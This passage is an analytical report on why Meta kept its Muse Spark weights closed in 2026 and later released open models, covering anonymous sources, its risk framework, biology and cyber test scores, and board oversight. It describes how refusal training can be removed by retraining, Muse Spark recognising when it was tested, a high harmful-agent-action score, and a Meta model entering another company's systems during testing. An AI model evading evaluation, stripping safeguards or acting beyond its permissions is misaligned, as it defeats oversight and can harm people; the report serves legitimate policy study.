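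Wang did not have full control, however. Zuckerberg was spending much of his time with the new group, and by January there were reports that Wang found his constant oversight stifling. Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta’s AI push as Mark Zuckerberg, Alexndr Wang clash* (2026) relays these claims, along with senior employees' doubts that Wang had enough experience. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Bloomberg's description of Zuckerberg as involved in day-to-day work. Wang's preference for closed models therefore mattered only as far as he could persuade Zuckerberg.

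In October Meta cut 600 jobs in MSL, some of them in the research laboratory LeCun had founded, and CNBC's sources said the cuts played a key role in his decision to leave. LeCun declined to comment. He had defended open models for years and was still reposting arguments for them in July, so he may also have disliked the turn to closed models, but none of CNBC's sources said that he left because of it.

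### The delay of March 2026

On 12 March 2026 the Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado from that month until at least May. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*, the Times had three sources. They said the model had fallen short of the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Two of them said it was better than Google's Gemini 2.5 but weaker than Gemini 3.0, which had been released in November.

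Reuters' *Meta pushes AI model ‘Avocado’ rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026) cites its own source, who gave the same ranking and expected a launch in May or June. The Times's sources also said that leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's products but had not decided. As in mid-2025, Meta was considering a competitor's closed model because its own might not be good enough.

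In the statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* (2026), Meta's spokesperson did not contest the delay or the test results. They said the next model would be good but, more importantly, would show how quickly the lab was progressing. Zuckerberg had told investors almost the same thing in January.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, less than four weeks after the Times reported a delay to May or later. Peers mentioned that report when covering the launch in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*. The newspaper's sources may have been wrong about the date, or Meta may have made faster progress than it expected or settled for a weaker model.

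The sources were more accurate about performance. Kahn reported that in Meta's own results, Muse Spark scored 89.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at just under 93%. Meta acknowledged that it was behind in coding and in long tasks carried out by agents. But the sources were too pessimistic about at least one subject, since Muse Spark beat all of those rivals on a hard test of health questions, with 42.8%.

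These sources described confidential tests of the model's performance and said poor results had caused the delay. Nobody was quoted as saying that Meta needed more time to deal with a biological hazard.

### The plan on the eve of the launch

On 6 April, two days before the launch, Axios reported the plan to publish versions of the new models "eventually" while keeping some of the largest closed. Its sources, whose number it did not give, said the conditions about safety risk and proprietary pieces would apply to any open release. This is the first of the anonymous accounts described here in which people familiar with the plans cited safety as a consideration.

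In December, Bloomberg's sources had called Wang an advocate of closed models. Axios' sources instead said he believed Meta could democratise access to AI and give developers an American open option, while OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on governments and businesses. He could hold both views if he wanted to close the best model and publish a lesser one. But the Axios account was also flattering and appeared just before a closed launch, and some of the sources may have wanted to reassure developers.

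MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* is inconsistent about which models Meta would release first. It first suggests that Meta might start with a few open versions, but later states that Meta would start with closed models "to manage safety risks and protect specifications". The later statement has the order right, but it gives safety and protecting specifications as reasons for the closed launch, whereas Axios had reported them as conditions for future open releases.

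Meta confirmed the main points soon afterwards. At the launch it said it hoped to publish future versions, and in August it began doing so, as Axios noted when recalling its April story. In October 2026 Wang said Meta would not publish its strongest model but would keep releasing excellent open ones, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026). Meta released an open model that week, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

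| Report | Sources | What they claimed | Reasons they gave | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 14 July 2025 | Two people | Leaders of the lab had discussed dropping Behemoth for a closed model | Behemoth's poor performance | Meta never released Behemoth, and its next flagship was closed |
| CNBC, 9 December 2025 | Unnamed people, number not given | Avocado could be proprietary and was due by the end of March | Llama 4's failure; DeepSeek's use of Llama | Closed launch on 8 April |
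| Bloomberg, 10 December 2025 | Unnamed people, number not given | Avocado might be closed and was due in spring | Control of the model and the ability to sell access | Closed launch in spring; paid public access from July |
| New York Times, 12 March 2026 | Three people | Meta had delayed Avocado to May or later | Weak results in reasoning, coding and writing | Launch came in April; the model still trailed on several tests |
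| Axios, 6 April 2026 | Unnamed people, number not given | Meta would eventually open some versions and keep some of the largest closed | Safety risk; keeping some pieces proprietary | Open releases in August and October; Muse Wonder stayed closed |

### What anonymous sources can establish

The sources have a good record on Meta's plans but a poorer one on launch dates. The publication dates of their reports matter more here, because they show that people in the lab were discussing a closed model by early July 2025, whatever anyone said about it afterwards.

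Motives are harder to establish this way. Someone who attended a meeting can report which arguments people made, but not which one persuaded Zuckerberg. Many of the sources may not have attended any such meetings. *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025) describes the new group working in a separate space beside Zuckerberg's office. Employees elsewhere in Meta may have known the group's reasoning only from gossip.

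People also leak for a purpose, and Siegler suspected that some of the July sources were trying to pressure Meta into staying open. Such sources would have had little reason to mention a reasonable safety argument for closing the model. Members of the old team might have preferred to blame the newcomers' ambitions.

The silence about safety before April 2026 is still some evidence against safety as a leading reason, and a rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how much. Suppose the sources for any one story had a 60% chance of not mentioning safety if it was a leading reason, and a 95% chance if it was not. Silence in one story then makes the safety explanation about 1.6 times less likely relative to the alternatives. Silence in the July story and both December stories makes it about four times less likely if the three sets of sources were independent. If the same few people talked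 to all the reporters, the figure stays close to 1.6. A reader who already had strong reasons to believe Wang's account could still believe it.

### Whether the danger came first

Zuckerberg's memo and the lab's discussion in July 2025 both came before there was a Muse model to test. None of the people quoted above mentioned any risk evaluation before April 2026. The reasons they gave were weak performance, Llama 4, DeepSeek and the chance to sell access.

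A defender of the safety explanation can reply, as with the memo, that Meta was planning for the models it expected to build. MSL also had to tell recruits and business partners early what sort of lab it would be. The cautious wording in December supports this defence too, since a source would say "could be closed" if Meta was waiting for test results.

This is a reasonable way to run a lab, but there is little sign that MSL's leaders reasoned this way in July. If they foresaw that the model would know too much about biological weapons, they had time to filter that material out before training began, which would have made an open release safer. Otherwise, something else led them to consider a closed model.

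The defender can reply that filtering might have weakened a model that Meta wanted to be good at health questions. Muse Spark did turn out to be unusually good at them. Meta might therefore have preferred to keep the knowledge in the model and the weights closed. If so, safety was a real constraint, but Meta also put the model's performance ahead of its openness.

Safety is a more plausible explanation for Meta's final decision than for its original interest in closed models. The warning signs that Wang later described could have appeared in the autumn of 2025, before CNBC and Bloomberg reported that Avocado might be closed and well before Meta had to choose how to launch it. A dated evaluation from those months would considerably strengthen his account. But the new lab had been discussing closed models since its first two weeks, so even that evaluation would show Meta finding a reason for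 a move it was already considering.

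## Whether Meta's risk thresholds required closed weights

Meta has written rules on how dangerous a model may be when the company releases it. If those rules barred Meta from releasing Muse Spark's weights, the company had to keep them private whatever Zuckerberg or Wang wanted. The rules allow Meta to publish a model in the lowest risk category but don't require it to, so Meta can keep such a model closed for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The rules can therefore explain the closed launch only if an open release would have broken them.

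### The 2025 rules and their replacement

Meta issued the first version of its risk rules, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta 2025), on 3 February 2025, two months before it released Llama 4. It had promised such rules in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version on 7 April 2026, the day before Meta launched Muse Spark.

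In both versions, Meta's staff start from catastrophes they want to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little training. They write scenarios for how each might happen, test how much a model would help, and assign the model to one of three levels.

| | 2025 version | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop only with safeguards |
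| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it. Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (in version 2, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant help. Release | The model could not substantially contribute. Deploy |
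| Who decides | A "leadership team", with no names or job titles | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

The change at the high level, from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", was smaller than it looks, because the 2025 rules already told staff to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, at which point they could release it. It was also unclear whether "do not release" covered Meta's own apps, because the glossary treated use in Meta's products as "closed deployment", separate from release to outsiders. In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a February 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader took Meta to be mostly saying that it would withhold a dangerous model's weights but might still offer the model through an API.

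Version 2 explicitly distinguished open from closed releases. When Meta's staff check the safeguards on a closed model, they must consider an attacker who can send it requests and knows the best ways to get around refusals. For an open release, they must also consider an attacker who can train the model further, and they must do some of that training themselves, on the dangerous subject, to estimate the most an attacker could do with the model. The 2025 text had only a general instruction to consider how outsiders might enhance a model.

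This was much stricter than Meta's earlier practice. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, examined Meta's technical report on Llama 3.1, the release that included the 405-billion-weight model. *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* concluded that Meta had apparently tested only the version with safety training for catastrophic risks, although anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply remove that training.

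Meta also dropped its 2025 statement that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem." In the matching passage of version 2, Meta mentions weights only as something it may share when its rules allow.

Version 2 also changed the baseline for judging risk, which affects the objection that a new open model adds little danger if a similar one is already available. Under the 2025 version, an outcome counted as catastrophic only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources, which could include other companies' AI. Version 2 excludes general-purpose AI from those existing tools, so under that wording a dangerous ability does not become acceptable just because another laboratory has already published it. But Meta seems not to have settled on one baseline, since both versions define an uplift study (an experiment on how much a model helps people) as comparing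 the model's users with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons, and as moderate or lower risk for cyberattacks and loss of control. It judged the risk that remained with safeguards acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's assistant.

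The high rating means that Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, which is a lower standard than showing that it would make an attack possible. Meta based the rating partly on multiple-choice tests of practical laboratory knowledge and on tasks in which the model used biological software.

| Score, % | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) |
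|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 26.1 |
| Work with human pathogens | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Computational biology, average of five tasks | 46.2 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 43.1 | 17.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused too many of these questions for Meta to score it. Among the models Meta did score, Muse Spark's results were typical of a leading model in early 2026. It scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on all four rows, but by only two or three points on two of them.

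Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk even though the best open-weight model did about as well on biology in Meta's tests of the steps that usually stop an attacker. Meta wrote that it had focused mainly on Muse Spark's absolute performance, so for the rating, at least, it used something close to a fixed threshold. This supports the safety explanation, because it suggests that Meta would not have justified an open release by pointing to Kimi.

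The ratings in the other two areas were less worrying. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Muse Spark solved 65.4% on the first attempt, against 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark completed none of ten realistic attacks that required moving through several machines. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, likewise found that the model could handle well-known techniques one at a time but could not reliably combine them into a complete attack.

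For loss of control, Meta looked at whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research beyond the company's ability to test the results, or evade the systems that monitor it. Meta judged that the model could do neither.

Meta tested the model at regular intervals during training and switched on chemical and biological protections before giving early versions to a small share of its users. Both facts are consistent with Wang's later statement that the warning signs appeared early in training, but Meta gave no dates for the tests.

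### Muse Spark through the procedure twice

Meta did the first of these two runs itself, for the assistant.

1. Staff rate the model with no safeguards. The result is high for chemical and biological risk.
2. A model at that level needs safeguards that bring the residual risk down to moderate or lower.
3. Staff choose a realistic attacker. Users of Meta AI can only send it requests, so the attacker is someone trying to talk the assistant out of refusing.
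4. Staff test the safeguards against that attacker. Version 2 gives an example of a pass mark on BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology: the system should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under standard attacks. Meta AI refused 98.0%, which leaves about ten prompts that got through. It refused more than 92% under each of five standard attacks.
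5. Wang and the director of alignment and risk accept the residual risk, and Meta deploys the model.

Meta published no assessment of what would happen if it released the same weights. The second run is therefore an inference from Meta's rules and test results.

An assessment of Muse Spark for open release would start from the same high rating, or a worse one. Meta's staff would have to train the model on dangerous biology and test it again, which could only confirm or raise their estimate of what it can do. They would also have to finish assessing the most extreme biological outcome in the framework, in which a well-resourced group develops a weapon with new capabilities. Meta thought Muse Spark might pose a similar level of risk there, but it put off a full assessment until a future deployment called for one.

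The attacker in this run has the model's weights and can retrain it. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published on launch day, and the safety report together describe five kinds of protection. Most of them depend on Meta running the model.

| Safeguard | Would it travel with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Yes. The model lacks what it never learned, but the holder can teach it the missing material or let it look things up |
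| Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse | Yes, until the holder trains it away |
| Refusal systems around the model | No. Meta could publish them as separate programs, but an attacker would not run them |
| Detecting and deterring people who keep trying | No |
| Monitoring live traffic and long-term patterns of use | No |

Data filtering is the protection most likely to last once a model's weights are released, but Meta did not disclose what it had filtered out. If it removed data on dangerous biology, enough remained for the model to score well above human experts in virology. Safety training would therefore be the main obstacle for an attacker with the weights.

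Meta's own testing shows how someone might overcome that obstacle. To measure the model's full ability, the company made a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches a model to refuse. Some safety material remained, and the model still refused a fair number of requests. Meta then rewrote the instructions given to the model before each request, which reduced refusals to a manageable level with no apparent loss of quality. Someone with the weights could not copy the first step exactly, because Meta started from a version that had never had the refusal training. But they could retrain the released version, and they could certainly write their own instructions.

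Suppose an attacker's training cut refusals on BioTIER to a made-up figure of 10%. The model would answer about 450 of the 501 prompts, and Meta would miss its example pass mark of 80%. The residual risk would stay high, so Meta could not release the model under version 2.

The other two areas would probably not have changed the result. Meta based its moderate rating for cyberattacks on the model's capabilities rather than its refusals, so removing the refusals would not have changed the rating, though further training in hacking might have.

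Meta's rules probably ruled out publishing the Muse Spark weights as they stood in April 2026, though Meta might still have found a way to publish. It could have retrained the model without the dangerous material, or shown that the model's refusals survived an attack on the weights. Its staff could also have argued that the model was not a "material factor" in an attack, since the framework lets them consider barriers such as the need for a laboratory and restricted materials. That argument would have been awkward after they had rated the same model as high risk.

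### Cyberattacks and Muse Spark 1.1

By July 2026 an open release would have been even harder. When Meta assessed Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards, it again rated the risk in chemistry and biology as high, and it could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity.

| Score at first attempt, % | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (break-in exercises) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
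| CyberGym (flaws in real software) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |

Under version 2, Meta first tests a model on simple exercises like those in Cybench. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk until Meta has finished testing realistic attacks. Muse Spark 1.1 did well on the simple exercises but almost never completed a realistic attack, and was far behind its rivals on such attacks. Meta's rating therefore looks cautious.

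The jump on Cybench also shows why the rule about further training matters. Meta built version 1.1 on the first Muse Spark and raised the score by 27 points in about three months. Few outsiders could train a model as well as Meta can, but weights rated moderate at release may no longer merit that rating after others train them further.

Muse Spark 1.1 was also much harder to trick than the first Muse Spark, with attackers succeeding 0.5% of the time rather than 25.2% on a test of forbidden requests. Meta ran the test without its outer safeguards, so anyone who downloaded the weights would have received this improvement too. However, the attackers could only write prompts, and people with the weights could also retrain the model, which may remove its resistance.

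Meta judged that Muse Spark 1.1 posed a moderate or lower risk with its safeguards in place, and it sold access to the model through an API. It treated the API as the riskiest way anyone could use the model, which means it was not considering an open release.

### Whether Llama 4 had crossed a threshold

When Zuckerberg published his memo on 30 July 2025, the 2025 rules were in force and Meta's newest models were the Llama 4 family. Meta had released two of them, Scout and Maverick, openly in April. The rules allowed this if Meta judged their risk to be moderate. Meta might also have thought the rules did not apply, since they covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, and Maverick arguably did not.

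Meta published little that would help an outsider tell which. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes the Llama 4 model card, in which Meta said it had paid extra attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, found a model card but no research paper. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) mentions complaints that Meta's safety report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. Meta does not appear to have published a rating of Scout, Maverick or Behemoth on its three-level scale.

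Meta's 2026 tests of Maverick give some idea of what earlier tests would have found. Maverick scored about half as high as Muse Spark in virology and scored zero on three of the five computational biology tasks. These results do not prove that Maverick was safe, but they are consistent with Meta's decision to release it.

Behemoth is a harder case because it was far larger than Maverick and may well have contained more knowledge of dangerous biology. If Meta had found it to be high risk, the company's already published policy would have given it a respectable reason not to release the model, but the people who spoke to reporters blamed weak performance. Meta published no risk rating for Behemoth. That is only weak evidence that it did not find high risk, because Meta did not promise a risk report for every frontier release until April 2026.

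The 2025 framework also doesn't fit Zuckerberg's memo well. The memo was about superintelligence, and the danger most people associate with that is humans losing control of it, but the framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. When the framework came out, Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objected that the company had considered only misuse by people. If Meta had concluded in July 2025 that its next models might escape control, it would have had no threshold to apply.

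Meta added loss of control in version 2, noting that this kind of risk may be about as likely however a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. If that is right, closed weights do little about the danger that the memo brings to mind, though a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers.

### Forbidden, costly, or cited afterwards

People who say that safety rules kept Muse Spark closed could mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

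They could mean that the framework forbade an open release. Nothing public supports this for the models Meta had in July 2025. For Muse Spark in April 2026, the framework probably did forbid releasing the finished weights, if the second run above is right. But Meta never published such a finding, and it would have had one to report if it had closed the model because an open release failed the test. Since Meta skipped the tests of malicious fine-tuning, it seems never to have checked whether the framework allowed an open release.

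A weaker claim, that the framework made an open release more difficult, best fits the events of spring and summer 2026. To publish the weights, Meta would have had to train a dangerous version of its own model, find protections that survived retraining, finish the assessment it had put off, and update its safety report. It could skip all of this by launching the model inside its own app. Meta had already delayed the model once, and more tests would have delayed it further.

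In June, Meta added a slower mode to Muse Spark in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), the company again left out malicious fine-tuning, and it prioritized abilities people could draw out through a chat window over those that would need an API or the weights.

A burden of this kind does not explain a decision by itself, because Meta could choose whether to take it on. Meta had also written the rule that created much of the burden, and had published it one day before a closed launch. The rule is sensible, and OpenAI had run the same kind of tests on gpt-oss eight months earlier, so it would be unfair to treat the rule as an excuse, though a reader might suspect that Meta raised the bar for open releases once it no longer planned to make one.

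The third possibility is that Meta's leaders cited the risk checks afterwards to justify a choice they had made for other reasons. This fits the original turn towards closed models fairly well, because the lab was discussing a closed model in July 2025, when Meta had no Muse model to test and no published rule about attackers who retrain a model. Wang gave the checks as the reason in May 2026. He may still have been right that Muse Spark triggered them, and the safety report supports that claim for biology.

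### Meta as its own judge

Whether the framework forbade anything depends on how firmly it binds Meta, which writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules. The two people who decide are the chief AI officer, whose division builds the models, and a director who works under him.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the most detailed recent criticism. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026, after version 2 came out. They gave Meta a D+ overall, which put it fourth, and a C− for its safety framework. The index credits Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, but recommends measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether the company follows its framework. It also lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that have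 weakened or dropped pledges to pause, a trend that reviewers called a "moving goalpost". In Meta's case this presumably refers to the critical level, where "stop" became "develop with mitigations". The institute wants much stricter control of AI than any of these companies do, and its grades reflect high standards, with a C+ as the top mark.

Meta's rules are not unusually vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found that loose commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A developer that adopted all the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%, three times the median score.

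One of Meta's limits illustrates the critics' concern. For loss of control, version 2's example of an acceptable result is a score of at most 50% on a test of whether a model takes harmful actions when working as an agent. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of this kind, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta published the limit the day before it launched Muse Spark, so its staff could have known the score when they set the limit. The limit applies only to models with certain abilities, and Meta called it illustrative. Still, an outside body would be unlikely to choose a limit just above one company's score and far above the scores of two rivals.

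Meta has not answered these critics point by point. Its closest reply was its launch-day statement, in which it called version 2 "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said that the same standards applied to open, API and closed models. In practice, an open model has more difficulty meeting the same standard, because it must keep risk equally low against a stronger attacker. Meta also promised that its reports would show where its evaluations had fallen short. In 2025 it had argued that the science of testing was not yet good enough to set definitive numerical thresholds for how much a model helps an attacker. That is a reasonable defence of some of the vagueness.

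The reports do include results that a company trying only to look good would have left out. Meta disclosed the 47.7% score and the strong performance of an open-weight model on its biology tasks. It also disclosed a finding by the testing group Apollo Research that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. Biosecurity specialists from SecureBio and other organisations helped design the tests and interpret the results. Outsiders therefore had some influence on the measurements, but none had a vote on whether a given level of risk was acceptable. Zuckerberg did not promise Meta's independent directors a role in that decision until August 2026.

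## What the return to open weights in 2026 shows

In an essay that Meta published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg promised the directors that role. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight language model since Llama 4. Two months later it released Muse Spark Open, a much stronger model. The two releases are a fair test of the four explanations of the retreat, because each explanation implies something different about which models Meta would publish, when, and what it would check first.

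### Balance of power as the basis of safety

Many people who work on AI safety hope to build a superintelligence that reliably pursues what is good for humanity. Zuckerberg called this idea "fundamentally flawed". He wrote that people disagree about what is good, so any single system would have to favour some of them over others. He wants safety to come from a balance of power instead, as in a democracy, where people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check.

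He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasoned the same way about hacking, as he had when speaking with Dwarkesh Patel in 2024.

On this theory, the danger comes from unequal access. Zuckerberg concluded that "the most dangerous scenario" was one in which leading laboratories trained powerful models and kept them for themselves, even if their reasons sounded responsible. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

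None of this requires anyone to publish weights. A superintelligent lawyer in Meta's app would do as well in court as a downloaded one, and most of the essay is about assistants that Meta would run and offer free or cheaply. Zuckerberg gave open weights a few paragraphs, in which he called open source a positive force against centralisation and promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". If concentrated power is the main danger, open weights matter more than he allowed, because Meta can change or withdraw a model that people use through its app.

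### How the reasoning had changed since July 2025

In the July 2025 memo, Zuckerberg treated the approach of superintelligence as a reason to be careful about releasing weights. The Decoder took this to mean that Meta probably would not release its most advanced models. In the essay, he expected superintelligence within a few years but treated this as a reason to spread AI as widely as possible.

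He also brought back two arguments from 2024, that defenders have more computing power than attackers and that open software becomes more secure. As evidence, he said that people handling a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities.

In its own tests, Meta found more danger over that year. By July 2026 its staff could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If Zuckerberg's caution had depended on measured risk, he should have expressed more worry in the essay than in the earlier document.

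His argument about biology was also weak as a guide to releasing weights. He asked for "additional humility" because history is little help in judging how likely an attack is. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he wrote, but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He said laboratories should keep reducing the risk in their models, while governments should control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy".

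That advice does not help with weights that people have already downloaded. The historical record is also mostly about people who had no expert assistant. In the essay, Zuckerberg did not mention the high ratings or that Wang had given biological risk as a main reason for closing Muse Spark three months earlier.

Zuckerberg also promised in the essay that Meta would offer a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see what people told their assistants. Automatic filters could perhaps still run in that mode, but Meta's staff could not review suspicious patterns of use, so the closed model would lose one of its safety advantages over downloaded weights.

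He did accept that defenders would "in some cases" have more advanced models than the public, and he wrote that laboratories should give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems early. But he wanted this to delay public releases as little as possible.

### What critics said

Shortly before the essay appeared, one of Meta's models had entered another company's systems during testing. Aguirre, who wants a pause in AI development, pointed to such incidents. In the essay, Zuckerberg responded to the worry about losing control by arguing that many rival agents would check each other. He added that billions of people would not adopt agents they could not trust, so any agent they did adopt would, by definition, be aligned with their interests. That argument assumes users can tell whether an agent is trustworthy, but people trust many products whose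 faults they have never seen.

Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, raised a different objection. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Lane as calling Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about open source, since people need shared access to AI to protect things like voting systems from hackers. Lane objected that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open. This objection tests Zuckerberg's theory well because a balance of power needs several strong developers as well as many users. Zuckerberg agreed that several laboratories with different values would help, but he also wrote that the balance would favour individuals if Meta led.

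After Meta launched Muse Wonder in October, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) described Zuckerberg as an "AI accelerationist" whose company had ended any hope of developers agreeing to slow down together. That criticism applies equally to open and closed models.

### The board's new power

Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that no one, including him, should make decisions about superintelligence alone. Meta's independent directors would therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other laboratories to adopt a similar arrangement and thought an industry-wide version would also help.

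This could be an improvement, since Wang would no longer judge his own division's models by criteria that his side had set. But the directors need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. He also did not explain whether they could block a release after an unfavourable review. Their power covers only safety, so they could object to weights that were too dangerous to publish, but they could not make Meta publish a safe model that it preferred to sell.

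Meta did not mention the directors when it announced Muse Spark Open, the first large test of the arrangement. It said only that "we" had evaluated the model and that the model had met the framework's thresholds.

### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion weights. They would normally take up about 55 gigabytes of memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta reduced this to under 20 gigabytes by storing each weight less precisely, in about four bits, which lowered accuracy by 1% or less on Meta's tests. A personal computer with one good graphics card can run the compressed model.

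Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, though Glimmer's model card does not specify which version of Spark. Zuckerberg had once proposed the same method for Behemoth. Glimmer shows that size was not much of an obstacle once Meta had a large model worth distilling.

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The licence has neither Llama's special rule for very large companies nor Llama 4's exclusion of developers in the European Union, so its terms are more open than those of any Llama model.

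Meta also gave up fairly little by releasing Muse Glimmer. Its model card compares it with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Excluding two safety tests, Muse Glimmer beat Qwen3.6-27B on 12 of 22 tests. For instance, it scored higher on a test of using software tools (75.5% against 62.5%) but lower on a test of operating a computer through its screen (65.9% against 75.6%).

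Meta's framework did not strictly apply, because Muse Glimmer was less capable than Muse Spark and so did not count as frontier AI. Meta assessed it anyway and rated every risk as moderate or lower. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those it had given Muse Spark. For biology and chemistry, it ran tests, some of which also appear in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). The table shows scores from both documents. Kimi K2.5 and the newer Kimi K3 are open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot.

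| Score, % | Muse Spark (closed, April 2026) | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 54.4 | 41.5 | 45.1 | 58.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7 | 37.0 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
| Work with human pathogens | 55.7 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 59.6 |

Meta reasoned that Muse Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats" because it was about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open-weight ones. Meta had moved away from that kind of comparison in its April framework, but by August it was willing to justify an open release partly by comparing the model with Kimi. It also relied on an absolute rating of Muse Glimmer.

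By then the comparison also fit the safety explanation less well. Kimi K3 beat the first Muse Spark on two of the three tests and came within two points of it in virology. By August, anyone could download a model with scores similar to those of the model whose weights Meta had withheld in April.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October, is a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion weights and can take in a million tokens at once.

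Meta says the "limited commercial terms" of its new Muse Model License let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some must pay or make a separate arrangement. Others can redistribute the model, as Unsloth did with *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a repackaged copy under the same licence. Meta therefore gave away its weak model on almost unlimited terms but attached commercial conditions to the strong one. These conditions might stop a large company from using Meta's work without paying.

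The licence did not stop seven hosting companies from selling access from the first day. Meta describes most of them as partners, so they may have agreed terms with it. Even so, a company determined to protect its own API would probably have kept them out.

When Meta promised these weights on 10 August, Muse Spark 1.2 was its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan reported. Meta told Axios that it would open "a version of" the model in the coming weeks. It published the weights nine weeks later, three days after Muse Wonder went on sale. By then, Meta had surpassed Muse Spark 1.2 twice, with Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

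Zuckerberg had given a reason for such a delay in the essay, although he was discussing America's lead over other countries. He wrote that rivals copy new ideas within months, but people always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". In his 2024 letter, he had used the same fierce competition to argue that releasing a model gives little away. If a two-month lead is worth that much, a company should sell its newest model first and publish it later.

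### Where the open model stands

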